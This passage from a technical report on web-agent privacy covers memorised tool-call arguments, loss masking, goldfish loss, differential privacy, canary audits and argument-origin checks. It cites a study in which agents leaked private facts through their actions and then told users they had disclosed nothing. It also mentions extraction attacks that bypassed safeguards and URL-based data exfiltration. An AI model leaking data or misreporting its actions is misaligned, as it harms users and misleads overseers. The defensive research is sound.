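Cleaning will miss some values, so the training settings matter too. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight passes. They counted an example as memorised if greedy decoding reproduced 20 tokens exactly, about the length of a short web address. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few passes, often before the models performed best on the task.

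The researchers also measured what share of the four- to six-token sequences in the true ending appeared in the model's output. This score usually rose before the model could reproduce the whole ending, so they tried stopping training when the average score passed 20%. They compared this with two changes to the loss. One penalises the model for becoming much more confident about short sequences than it was before fine-tuning. The other, the goldfish loss, leaves some tokens out of the calculation. The table gives averages over the six models in the comparison.

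| Method | Examples memorised | Loss in task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.4% | – |
| Stopping early | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Penalty on short sequences | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Goldfish loss | 6.1% | 5.2% |

Stopping early is the easiest of these because it needs no change to the loss, but it reduced performance the most. An agent has to learn long sequences of actions, so it might need more passes over the data than these tasks did. A developer can save the model after each pass and choose the earliest version that performs well enough. A single pass doesn't reliably prevent memorisation of a string if the data still contains many copies of it.

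### Masking values absent from the context

Loss masking usually excludes tokens by role. The setup in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, applies the loss to all of the model's own text, including every argument in its tool calls.

A finer mask could exclude individual values from the loss. For each argument, a script would check whether the value appears earlier in the trace, allowing for different encodings and date formats. If a value such as `8f3a91c2` doesn't, the script would set mⱼ to 0 for its tokens, so training would no longer push the model to reproduce them. The script could leave later occurrences in the loss, because the model can copy them from the first.

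The script should mask absent values that look random or personal, or that occur in only a few traces. It shouldn't mask every absent value, because a good search query often contains words that the task didn't use, and a useful agent remembers some public addresses.

The evidence for this comes from masking whole inputs. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that recovers users' queries from fine-tuned models. The attack failed when the developers had left the queries out of the loss. By contrast, Szep and colleagues extracted names that appeared only in the inputs of their hospital records, but some of those names matched by chance. In one test, the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model produced 1,604 matches with names in the data, while the original model, which had never seen the records, produced 1,940. Masked text still affects the weights indirectly,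 so masking reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Masking also leaves `sid=` in the trace without teaching the model what to write after it, so the model may invent an identifier in live use. Deleting the whole parameter is better where the page works without it, because the model then learns to leave it out.

### Dropping random tokens from the loss

The goldfish loss doesn't require anyone to identify the sensitive values. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, define it as:

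L = − (1/|G|) · Σᵢ Gᵢ · log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 0 for about one token in k and 1 for the rest, and |G| is the number of tokens where Gᵢ is 1. The model still reads the dropped tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. When it later reproduces the passage, it has to guess each dropped token, and one wrong guess usually makes its output diverge from the recorded text.

Hans and colleagues decide whether to drop each token by computing a hash, a fixed scrambling function, of the 13 tokens before it, so that every copy of a passage has the same gaps. If the gaps differed between copies, one copy would supply the tokens missing from another.

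In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorised 84 of the articles with the ordinary loss, but none when a quarter of the tokens were dropped from the loss. *Democratizing AI* (2025) extended the method to models with 70 and 405 billion parameters and reduced exact copying to about the level for articles the models had not been trained on. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that dropping only 2% of tokens greatly reduced the copying of long passages the model had seen 128 times, while benchmark scores stayed similar. The main drawback is extra training. With a quarter of the tokens dropped, Hans and colleagues needed 26.7 billion tokens of text for the model to learn as much as it did from 20 billion with the ordinary loss.

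These results are for long passages, and short strings benefit much less. If each token has a 25% chance of being dropped, 10% of eight-token identifiers (0.75⁸) have no gaps. With a 2% chance, 85% have no gaps. An identifier with one gap is still easy to complete, because the missing character has only 16 possible values.

The rigid format of tool calls could cause two further problems. The 13 tokens before part of an identifier often include other parameters, so the hash may drop different tokens from the same identifier when the address changes slightly. In standard syntax, the same 13 tokens occur in every call, so if the hash drops the token that follows them, the model is never trained to write a particular bracket or parameter name. Developers can avoid this second problem by always counting the format's fixed tokens in the loss. The goldfish loss therefore seems most useful as a backup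 to targeted masking, mainly for long addresses and queries that the script missed.

### Adapters

The small matrices that LoRA adds to a model are one kind of adapter. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* provides more evidence that they offer little protection by themselves. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average overlap between extracted and real queries was 40.0% with LoRA and 43.3% without it. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 30.6% with LoRA and 29.8% without it. When Szep and colleagues raised the LoRA rank eightfold, the total number of extracted names stayed the same, but the names belonged to more people.

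Prompt-based tuning trains a set of vectors that the model processes alongside its input. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation stayed low with this method even in larger models, but increased with model size under methods that change the weights. These experiments didn't test whether prompt-based tuning can teach an agent to use tools well.

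A practical advantage of adapters is that a developer can train one per customer and load it only for that customer's requests, so one company's traces can't leak into another's searches. However, customers then no longer benefit from each other's data, and employees of the same company can still receive each other's details.

### Differentially private training

All the methods so far reduce memorisation without guaranteeing a limit. Differential privacy limits how much one part of the training data can affect the result. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one protected unit, and for any set of outcomes S:

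Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The usual method limits the size of the update that each example can cause during training, then adds random noise. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nothing done to the model afterwards can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The guarantee therefore holds at any temperature and for any prompt. The paper also notes that repeated training on the same data adds to the privacy loss.

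Suppose D contains Marta's trace, D′ does not, and ε is 8 with a δ of 0.00001. A model trained without the trace has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of guessing her session identifier in a given call. Since e⁸ is 2,981, a model trained with the trace has a chance of at most about 0.0000007 plus δ, or roughly 1 in 90,000. Over a million similar calls, the upper limit on the chance of guessing it at least once is about 70%, which is a weak guarantee. With ε at 50, the limit exceeds 100% even for a single call, so it guarantees nothing.

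### Choosing the protected unit

The guarantee covers only the unit in which D and D′ differ. If that unit were a token, the formula would limit the effect of the `8` in `8f3a91c2`, but not the effect of the whole identifier or of its other occurrences. A whole trace is a better unit, but developers have to check that their training software uses it, because such software often cuts a trace into several examples and may protect each one separately.

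If Marta appears in 40 traces, protecting each trace with an ε of 2 gives her a combined ε of 80. Hans and colleagues likewise say that differential privacy fails when a document appears many times. For traces of real use, the unit of protection should therefore be a person. The developer groups all of that person's traces and limits their combined effect on each update. This requires more noise and a record of which traces belong to whom. Grouping by account isn't enough if colleagues book trips for Marta, because she would then appear in their groups too. For traces of software-written tasks, where nobody's data recurs, protecting each whole trace may be enough.

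Published methods use various units. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects individual prompts, for instance, and cites earlier work on protecting users.

### Measured gains and costs of private training

Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, planted about 90 copies of a sentence with a secret code in the training data of two GPT-2 models. Without differential privacy, exposure reached its maximum with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Differential privacy reduced exposure sharply even at an ε of 50, and stricter settings added little more. Protection in practice was therefore much better than the formal guarantee, which covered single examples and was almost meaningless at an ε of 50. Differential privacy also made the models worse at predicting text, especially at low ε. The models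 are small and date from 2019, and testing one attack doesn't show that stronger attacks would fail.

Szep and colleagues got more mixed results with newer models. For Llama 3.2 1B, averaged over several runs, private training reduced the number of matching names from 1,562 to 327, while the score on the hospital task fell only from 0.719 to 0.701. When the prompt also gave the first letter of each name, the number fell only from 9,835 to 7,013. The training was unstable, and some of the models produced repetitive text, which may account for part of the drop.

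For an 8-billion-parameter model, preference training after SFT reduced matches in the first-letter test much more than differential privacy did. The researchers marked the original text as the rejected answer and a version with masked names as the preferred one. Matches fell from 7,564 to 43, compared with 6,594 under differential privacy. The task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701, compared with 0.715 under differential privacy. But preference training mainly teaches the model not to write names, so the names may still be in the weights. An agent trained this way might also write a mask when its user asks it to book a room in Marta's name.

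Wu (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, describes the performance loss from private fine-tuning as still substantial, even with LoRA, and proposes training only selected parts of the model to reduce it. The loss could be larger for web agents, because noise that slightly lowers the accuracy of each token makes a long address much more likely to contain an error. Private training is easiest to justify for traces of real users, because a script is bound to miss some personal details and the developer can't know which.

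## Testing an agent for memorised tool calls before release

Cleaning the traces misses some values, and careful training only reduces memorisation, so a developer still needs to find out what the finished agent has memorised and how often it writes that data in tool calls. One way is to plant made-up secrets in the traces, train the agent on them, then run it on a simulated web and check its tool calls for the secrets. Researchers have tested the parts of this procedure on other models, but nobody seems to have published a test of the full procedure on a web agent.

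### Planting canaries

A developer who searches an agent's calls only for real values may overlook those that cleaning missed. With canaries, which are random sequences inserted into the training data, the developer knows every string, how often it occurs and where. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer*. They inserted canaries a varying number of times, then trained a test model with the same settings as the final one.

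For a web agent, canaries belong wherever real traces contain sensitive strings:

| Place | Example canary | Possible strings |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | `Orsa Velmund`, with each name drawn from a list of 1,024 | 2²⁰, about 1 million |
| URL path | `/booking/qzkvtr` | 26⁶, about 309 million |
| URL parameter | `sid=4e0b7d16` | 16⁸, about 4.3 billion |

Canaries could appear in 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 traces. Each combination of place and count needs two versions, one in which the task or an earlier tool result shows the value and one in which only the call contains it, because models memorise values of the second kind much more strongly. With 20 canaries for every combination, the developer needs 600 canaries and 3,720 traces. These should replace ordinary traces so that the amount of training stays the same. In a collection of 33,000 traces, the size of OffSeeker's, they would make up 11%,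 which is enough to affect the agent's training. Putting several canaries into one trace reduces that share, but their results are then not independent.

Mixing canaries that appear different numbers of times can distort the results, because frequent canaries can make rarer ones easier to memorise. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' bank task, frequent canaries raised the median exposure of canaries that appeared four times from 3.36 to the maximum. A mixed set may therefore overstate the risk for rare strings, and a second training run with only single-copy canaries would show by how much.

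The choice of string also affects how much leaks. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compared several kinds of canary while pre-training a small OLMo 2 model. It reports that canaries made of rare tokens consistently leaked the most, and that the other kinds leaked significantly only when they appeared 16 times. Carlini and colleagues recommend unusual strings for estimating the worst case and ordinary-looking ones for the average case. The random identifier and the plausible name in the table cover some of this range.

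### Choosing tasks and temperatures

Suppose one canary trace concerns Ribeira House, an invented hotel in Porto, and its page fetch ends in `sid=4e0b7d16`. The test tasks can range from unrelated to nearly identical:

| Similarity | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | A request to compare two electric bikes |
| Same kind of task | A request for a quiet hotel in Turin |
| Same city | A request for a quiet hotel in Porto |
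| Same site | A question about quiet rooms at Ribeira House in October |
| Same task | The recorded task, without the canary |
| Forced opening | The recorded run up to `sid=`, for the model to continue |

In every row but the last, the agent works normally, so the results show how readily it leaks. The forced opening in the last row shows what the model can reproduce under favourable conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues advise testing three times, with the secret visible, hidden, and replaced by another. A model that writes the replacement is copying it, while one that writes the original when it's hidden is recalling it.

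The developer should run each task at the temperature planned for release, with greedy decoding, and at one or two other settings, as separate tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested.

Each task also needs several runs. In the prompt comparison by Barmina and colleagues, under 1% of individual outputs prompted by everyday sentences contained a long match with the training data, but 3.3% to 7.2% of the sentences produced such a match at least once in ten attempts.

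### Simulating the web

An agent under test could put a real traveller's name or a session identifier that still works into a tool call. The developer should therefore block all outgoing traffic, including domain-name lookups, and answer the calls from stored pages or simulated sites. This also makes runs easier to compare. *WebHarbor* (2026) points out that changing content, bot detection and regional restrictions undermine controlled tests on live sites.

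*TimeWarp* (2026) uses imitation encyclopedia, news and shopping sites, each with its own search function. *StressWeb* (2026) lists other systems, including REAL, a set of simulated websites that removes random variation. But according to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), simulated sites support few kinds of interaction, and stored copies restrict where an agent can go. *WebHarbor* adds that a convincing copy may lack working search or booking functions. An agent that gets stuck on such a site makes fewer calls, so it has fewer chances to leak memorised data.

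The server should also log the full address of each call, then ignore unfamiliar parameters when it looks for the page. If it recognises only exact addresses, a call with a memorised identifier will return an error, and the rest of the run will no longer resemble live use. Some simulated search results should omit session identifiers and others should be empty, because a model is more likely to recall a value when it has none to copy.

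### Recording every argument

The log should contain the raw text of each call, saved before any software parses, shortens or rejects it. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a report on training coding agents, describes a recorder that saved an empty object in place of any arguments it couldn't parse. In each of five runs, the system counted 61 or 62 tool calls, but the saved trace contained only 4 to 42. A developer can catch such gaps by comparing the two counts for every run.

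The log also needs the full context before each call, including any tool results that the software later removed. Without it, nobody can tell whether the agent copied a string or recalled it.

### Calculating exposure

A model may have partly memorised a canary without writing it. The developer can detect this with the exposure score from the OpenAI tests, log₂ N − log₂ r, where N is the number of possible strings and r is the hidden canary's rank among them. For the session identifier, N is 2³², so a canary ranked first scores 32 and one ranked 4,096th scores 32 − 12 = 20.

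Ranking 4.3 billion strings would take too long, so the developer can draw 65,535 random identifiers and rank the canary among them. If it comes 16th out of the resulting 65,536, its exposure is:

log₂ 65,536 − log₂ 16 = 16 − 4 = 12

About one identifier in 4,096 is then at least as likely as the canary. If the canary ranks first, it scores 16, the highest score this sample allows, but its exposure among all possible identifiers could be as high as 32. Carlini and colleagues estimated such high values by fitting a curve to the sampled probabilities and extrapolating.

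High exposure doesn't mean that the agent will write the string. In one test in "The Secret Sharer", a small model was trained on the sentence "The random number is 281265017". The model ranked this number first among a billion candidates, about 15 times as likely as the runner-up. But its most likely first digit was 0, so greedy decoding would not have produced the number. The developer should therefore also report the probability of the complete string, which Hayes and colleagues' method calculates without sampling.

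Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, and very rare canaries showed no sign of memorisation. They suggest using such results to set a limit on how often a unique sequence may occur in the training data.

### Control canaries

Even a model that has memorised nothing will rank some canaries highly by chance. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, Jagielski (2023) calculated that random ranking would give a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44, with a quarter of the canaries scoring at least 2.

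To check this, the developer can draw extra canaries in the same way and keep them out of training. If these controls also have a median well above 1, something is wrong with the test. For example, a copy may have ended up in the training data, or the canaries may be more predictable than the strings they are compared with.

Controls also show how surprising one canary's result is. Cooper and colleagues use the formula

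p = (1 + k) / (m + 1)

where m is the number of controls and k is how many of them score at least as high as the canary. A canary that beats all 999 controls has a p of 0.001. This covers one canary at a time. With a cut-off of 1%, a test of 600 canaries would produce about six false alarms even if the model had memorised none of them.

Exposure can also disprove a claim of differential privacy. Jagielski shows that ε must be at least ln 2 × (median exposure − 1). A median of 8 for canaries that each appear in one trace implies an ε of at least 4.9. If the developer claimed an ε of 2 per trace, either the claim is wrong or the result comes from sampling error.

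### A model trained without the trace

Real arguments are harder to judge, because nobody drew them at random from a known set. The developer can instead train a control model on the same data without the trace in question, then give both models the same tasks. If both write `casadorio.example/rooms`, the address is either guessable or learned from other data. If only the model trained on Marta's trace writes `8f3a91c2`, the trace is almost certainly the source.

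Training a control for every trace would take far too much compute. Two models are enough if the traces are split into halves and one model is trained on each, so that each model serves as the control for the other's half. Both models learn from less data than the release version, so they may memorise different strings. The original model, before any fine-tuning, requires no extra training but is a weaker control, because it may fail to write a recorded address only because it hasn't learned the format of the tool calls.

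All traces of the same person, account or task must go into the same half, or the control's training data will contain the string too. Cooper and colleagues had this problem when they used a recent *Hunger Games* novel as a control for an older one. The new book quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was probably in the model's training data, so they had to remove the quotations.

### Matching live arguments to recorded ones

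The simplest check looks for an exact copy of a whole recorded argument, but it misses copies with small changes. Two measures that allow for differences are the longest string of characters that two arguments share and edit distance, the number of character edits needed to turn one argument into the other. The table compares four live calls with the corresponding calls in Marta's trace. The user never mentioned Marta, and `d07e64b5` is a new identifier that the agent copied from a search result.

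| Live argument | Longest shared string | Edit distance | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `casadorio.example/rooms?city=lisbon&sid=8f3a91c2` | 36 characters | 23 | Yes |
| `casadorio.example/rooms?city=lisbon&utm_source=spring_mail&sid=d07e64b5` | 63 characters | 8 | No |
| `Marta Lindqvist Lisbon May` | 16 characters | 38 | Yes |
| `quiet hotel Santa Apolónia Lisbon lift` | 34 characters | 26 | No |

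None of the four is an exact copy. For both the addresses and the queries, the harmless call scores closer to the recording on the other two measures, because most of a typical argument is public text. So the developer should split each argument into parameter values, path segments and names, discard anything that came from the context, and compare each remaining piece with the recording.

Passwords and identifiers are usable only if they match exactly, but a near miss can still be evidence of memorisation. Only 120 identifiers differ from `8f3a91c2` in a single character, so a model is very unlikely to write one of them by chance. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* counts any output within a set edit distance as extracted, which suits misspelt names and long paths. *Extracting alignment data in open models* uses embeddings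 to measure similarity of meaning, which can find a reworded description of Marta's trip. This method also flags other people's searches for a quiet hotel in Lisbon, so it's better for choosing calls for a person to review than for counting leaks.

### Common and rare values

A page such as Wikipedia's article on Lisbon may occur in hundreds of traces, and many live agents will open it for good reasons, so a match is not necessarily a sign of memorisation. Ordinary search queries can also match the training data without being memorised. Barmina and colleagues found that even test prompts that were not in the training data shared strings averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens with it, and many search queries are no longer than that.

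For random values, the expected number of chance matches depends on how many values are possible. Suppose the agent makes 100,000 calls, each containing a random identifier, and the developer searches them for 200 canaries. The expected number of chance matches is 100,000 × 200 / 16⁸, or about 0.005, if the identifiers have eight hexadecimal characters, but 2,000 if they are four-digit codes.

In ordinary text, a longer match is stronger evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from later articles. The model reproduced the 50-token endings of 0.74% of the training passages but of only one later passage, and that ending turned out to have been in the training data too.

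More outputs also produce more matches by chance. Cooper points out that the models in the disputed study of memorised books generated about 100 times as much text as each book contains. An audit should therefore give the control model the same number of tasks and runs as the model under test, and report the difference in matches.

### Calculating an upper bound

If the agent makes 3,000 independent calls without a leak, the 95% upper bound on its leak rate is about 0.1%. This is because the chance of seeing no leaks at a true leak rate of p is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. At a million calls a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 leaks a day. Lowering the bound to one leak a day would take about three million independent calls without a leak.

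The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If an event doesn't occur in n trials, the upper bound is about 3/n. Medical researchers apply it to side effects that didn't occur in a clinical trial. It first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

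The bound applies only to calls like those in the test. If one live call in 100,000 closely resembles a recorded trace, a sample of 3,000 typical calls has only a 3% chance of including one. Separately testing tasks that resemble the traces is much more efficient. If 3,000 calls on such tasks produce no leaks, the leak rate for these calls is at most about 0.1%. A service with a million calls a day would make about ten of them, so it would leak at most once every 100 days on average. This assumes that the estimate of ten a day is right and that the test covered a representative sample of the traces.

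### Why calls from one run are not independent

The calls in a run share a task and much of their context. If the first call contains a memorised name, later calls can copy it. If the task doesn't trigger the memory at the start, it may not trigger it later either. Repeated runs of the same task also resemble each other, and they are usually identical with greedy decoding and a fixed simulated web.

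Suppose the 3,000 calls come from 250 runs of 12 calls each, and the runs come from 25 tasks with ten attempts at each. The bound then depends on what the developer can treat as independent:

| Independent unit | Number without a leak | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 3,000 | 0.1% of calls |
| Run | 250 | 1.2% of runs |
| Task | 25 | 11% of tasks |

If the task largely determines whether the agent leaks, the last row is the most realistic. Adding new tasks then lowers the bound much more than repeating old ones.

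When the agent does leak, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for results that rise and fall together:

SE = √( SE₀² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of calls, sᵢ is 1 if call i leaks and 0 if not, and s̄ is the average of sᵢ across all calls. The sum covers every ordered pair of different calls from the same run. If 30 of the 3,000 calls leak, the rate is 1% and the ordinary standard error is 0.18 percentage points. If those 30 leaks come from five runs with six leaks each, the clustered standard error is 0.44 points, and the 95% interval widens from 0.6–1.4% to 0.1–1.9%. The wider interval is still approximate because only five runs leaked.

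Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions per passage. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does these calculations. If no leaks appear in the test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the developer needs the rule of three instead. To compare the agent with its control model, Miller recommends giving both the same tasks and analysing the difference on each one, which removes much of the variation due to task difficulty.

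### What ordinary prompts can miss

An agent that never leaks training data on ordinary tasks may still have memorised a great deal of it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much more memorised text chat models can produce after fine-tuning. They gave each model 1,000 short snippets from Wikipedia and counted the output tokens that belonged to strings of at least 50 tokens also found in a 9-terabyte collection of web text. They then fine-tuned the models, using two different sets of data, to complete text instead of holding a conversation, and repeated the test.

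| Model | Original chat model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.3–16.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8–11.4% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0% | 0.1–1.4% |

The researchers excluded matches with the fine-tuning data, so most of the additional text must have come from earlier training. Chat training had mainly stopped the models from writing that text. Another attack used only prompts and recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for about $200, but OpenAI has since blocked it.

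These figures are little evidence of how often ordinary users would see memorised text, because the snippets weren't real requests and the fine-tuning changed the models' weights. The figures could also leave out memorised training text that wasn't in the web collection. Nasr and colleagues studied models from 2023 and 2024, but the problem persisted in newer ones. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 77% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. When they bypassed safeguards, they recovered 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4% from GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four, and popular books are much easier to memorise than a string from a single trace.

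A developer shouldn't dismiss high exposure or a successful forced opening just because the ordinary tasks produced no leaks, since different wording or later fine-tuning could bring the string out. If the string is a real value, the safest response is to remove it from the traces and retrain from a model that never saw it. If it's a canary, the developer should look for real values that occur about as often and in the same part of a call. The developer should also repeat the audit after every model update, because strings that seem forgotten can return.

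## Checking tool calls before they leave the agent

Even a careful audit leaves some chance of a leak, so a developer may also want software that inspects each tool call before it runs. A chatbot's provider can filter a reply before sending it, but a web agent sends requests that cannot be recalled while it is still working. If the agent searches for "Marta Lindqvist" in its first step, a filter on the final answer runs too late to stop the search, and the answer may not mention her at all.

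The final answer is also an unreliable record of what the agent sent. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), agents read a private fact on one website, such as the user's trade union, and then worked on a task on another. The user had told them not to share personal details with any website. Agents that knew the secret still revealed it through their actions in 61.1% of sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user in its final answer that it had disclosed nothing. These secrets came from the agent's context, not from its training data. An agent is unlikely to report a memorised name more reliably, since nothing in its context shows that the name belongs to a stranger.

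### Who receives a leaked call

| Recipient | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Search provider | The full query, its time, and other queries from the same run |
| Operator of the requested website | The full address with its URL parameters, form entries and clicks |
| Analytics company with a script on the page | Page views, clicks and scrolling |
| Operator of a proxy, logging service or browser extension | Possibly every query and address |
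| Internet provider, company network or VPN provider | Domain names, their order, timing and the amount of data |

In the hotel example, the search provider would receive Marta's name and the hotel would receive her session identifier. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, and that the user may never notice a request made in the background. Anthropic's documentation for its page-opening tool, *Web fetch tool*, warns that site owners may keep URL parameters even when Anthropic retains no data. Search queries can also reach people outside the search provider, as when website owners saw queries from ChatGPT.

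Some agents send far more than a name. In a September 2025 test described in Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web*, Perplexity's Comet browser copied a user's conversation history into another company's search box.

Encryption normally hides queries and full addresses from the network operator, but the operator can still see domain names, which can reveal a lot about the user. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) found in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* that research agents visit 70 to 140 domains per task, in a pattern unlike human browsing. Using only the domains and the timing of visits, they recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, by their own measure of similarity. Over several sessions, they inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. Decoy tasks and limits on which sites the agent visits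 made the attacks 29% less effective on average. The researchers assumed that the user had no VPN or encrypted domain lookups.

A network operator therefore wouldn't see Marta's name or session identifier, but would see the domain of any recalled address and attribute the visit to the current user. If the recorded trace concerned a clinic, a leak could make the current user appear to be seeking treatment there.

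Several harmless-looking queries can also reveal a fact together. In an example from *MosaicLeaks*, an agent searches twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a company called Lee's Market, then looks for something connected with 15%. Anyone who sees all three queries can infer that the company's traffic grew by 15%. An agent could similarly spread details of Marta's trip over several searches, so a checker needs a record of the whole run.

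### An argument-origin check

An argument-origin check looks for the source of each value in a call. It could work as follows:

1. Split the call into fields, such as the parts of an address or the names, dates and numbers in a search query.
2. Decode each value and convert it to a standard form, for example lower case and a single date format.
3. Look for the value in the user's request and in earlier tool results.
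4. If it isn't there, compare it with a list of known constants, such as `lang=en` and the common words of search queries.
5. If it isn't on the list either, strip it from the call. If the call doesn't work without it, hold the call.

Step 3 ignores the model's own reasoning and earlier calls, because otherwise a memorised name would pass the check once the model had written it. Tool results can cause the same problem if they repeat the model's text. For example, if the agent runs a Python program that prints a memorised address, the printed address counts as a tool result. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a newer Chinese edition of the documentation, describes this case and how developers can exclude the results of chosen tools.

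Suppose another user asks for a quiet hotel in Lisbon in October, and the agent searches for `Marta Lindqvist quiet hotel Santa Apolónia Lisbon`. The search result shows `casadorio.example/rooms`, but the agent requests the full address from Marta's trace. The table compares this run with the original run.

| Value | Marta's own run | The other user's run |
|---|---|---|
| `Marta Lindqvist` | In the task: allow | Absent: strip |
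| `quiet hotel`, `Lisbon` | In the task: allow | In the task: allow |
| `Santa Apolónia` | In the task: allow | Absent: strip |
| `casadorio.example/rooms` | In the search result: allow | In the search result: allow |
| `city=lisbon` | In the search result: allow | City in the task: allow |
| `utm_source=spring_mail` | In the search result: allow | Absent: strip |
| `sid=8f3a91c2` | In the search result: allow | Absent: strip |

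The other user's agent then searches for `quiet hotel Lisbon` and opens `casadorio.example/rooms?city=lisbon`. Flagging the station was arguably a false alarm, because it's a public place that a helpful agent might suggest, but the search still works without it.

Anthropic's tool applies a simpler rule to whole addresses and only opens one that has already appeared in a user message or an accepted tool result. It would reject the recalled address because the search result showed a shorter one. The tool also refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or access key, unless the user's message or the developer's system prompt supplied it. Anthropic introduced the rule mainly to stop attackers from tricking the model into sending private data out in an address. The rule should also work against memorised addresses, but there seem to be no published measurements of this, and it doesn't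 cover search queries.

### False alarms from the check

An agent sometimes recalls an address from its training, such as that of Wikipedia's article on Lisbon, and saves a search by opening it directly. An origin check would hold this call. OpenAI handles such cases with an index of public addresses, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. An agent can automatically open any address in the index. For other addresses, the software prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

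The index would probably contain `casadorio.example/rooms`, but not the version with Marta's session identifier. Checking against the index could still miss some leaks, because private addresses sometimes become public by mistake, as did the password-reset links that Ramadan and colleagues found. It can also cause false alarms, because some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and its software then has the user confirm every link to those sites.

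An agent may also change the form of a value that it read in its context:

| In the context | In the call | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 May | `checkin=05-14&nights=2` | Date conversion and arithmetic |
| Quiet hotel with a lift | `hotel tranquilo com elevador` | Translation |
| Marta Lindqvist | `TWFydGEgTGluZHF2aXN0` | Decoding of Base64, a common way to write data as plain characters |

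A developer can avoid most translation problems by checking only names, numbers and random-looking strings in search queries. More flexible matching reduces false alarms but makes accidental matches more likely. Short values can match by accident even when the check requires an exact match. If the pages an agent has read contain 500 different four-digit numbers, a memorised four-digit code has a 5% chance of being among them.

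### Private data that passes the check

The origin check doesn't test whether the recipient needs a value. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with 246 tasks on copies of shopping, forum and software-development sites. Each task came with personal information that the agent didn't need. Most of the agents sent some of it in 12% to 46% of tasks. In one example, an agent had to comment on a code change and also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. That information was in the context, so an origin check would have allowed the comment.

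The researchers used a language model to judge each action because keyword matching alone would miss some disclosures. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) did the same for facts that an agent implied without stating. In their example, a shopper who happens to be divorced needs glucose test strips. String matching would catch a search for strips "for recently divorced women", but not one for "single mom".

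An agent's clicks can reveal as much as the text it types. Roh and colleagues ran agents 1,080 times on Amazon and eBay. On Amazon, GPT-4o in the Browser-Use framework openly revealed irrelevant details 905 times through actions such as clicks, and 182 times through typed text. An origin check would not flag a click on a filter labelled "Recently Divorced", because the label comes from the page.

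Telling an agent to be careful doesn't reliably prevent leaks. In a small test by Roh and colleagues with 13 invented shoppers, an instruction to avoid irrelevant information raised the rate of disclosures from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing that information before the run eliminated the risk of revealing it and improved task success by up to 17.9 percentage points. In *MosaicLeaks*, reinforcement learning with a penalty for revealing private information cut the share of runs with a leak from 34.0% to 6.5%, while accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. These methods target information in the context, and it's unclear whether the training would also make a model less likely to write memorised names.

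### Blocklists of training strings

A checker can compare a value with a list of sensitive strings from the traces instead of determining where the value came from. A Bloom filter makes such a list small and fast to search. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a string, the software uses several hash functions to turn it into positions in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a string, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the string was never added. If all are 1, the string is probably on the list, but other strings may have set those bits.

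The number of bits needed for N strings with a false-alarm rate of f is:

m = − N · ln f / (ln 2)²

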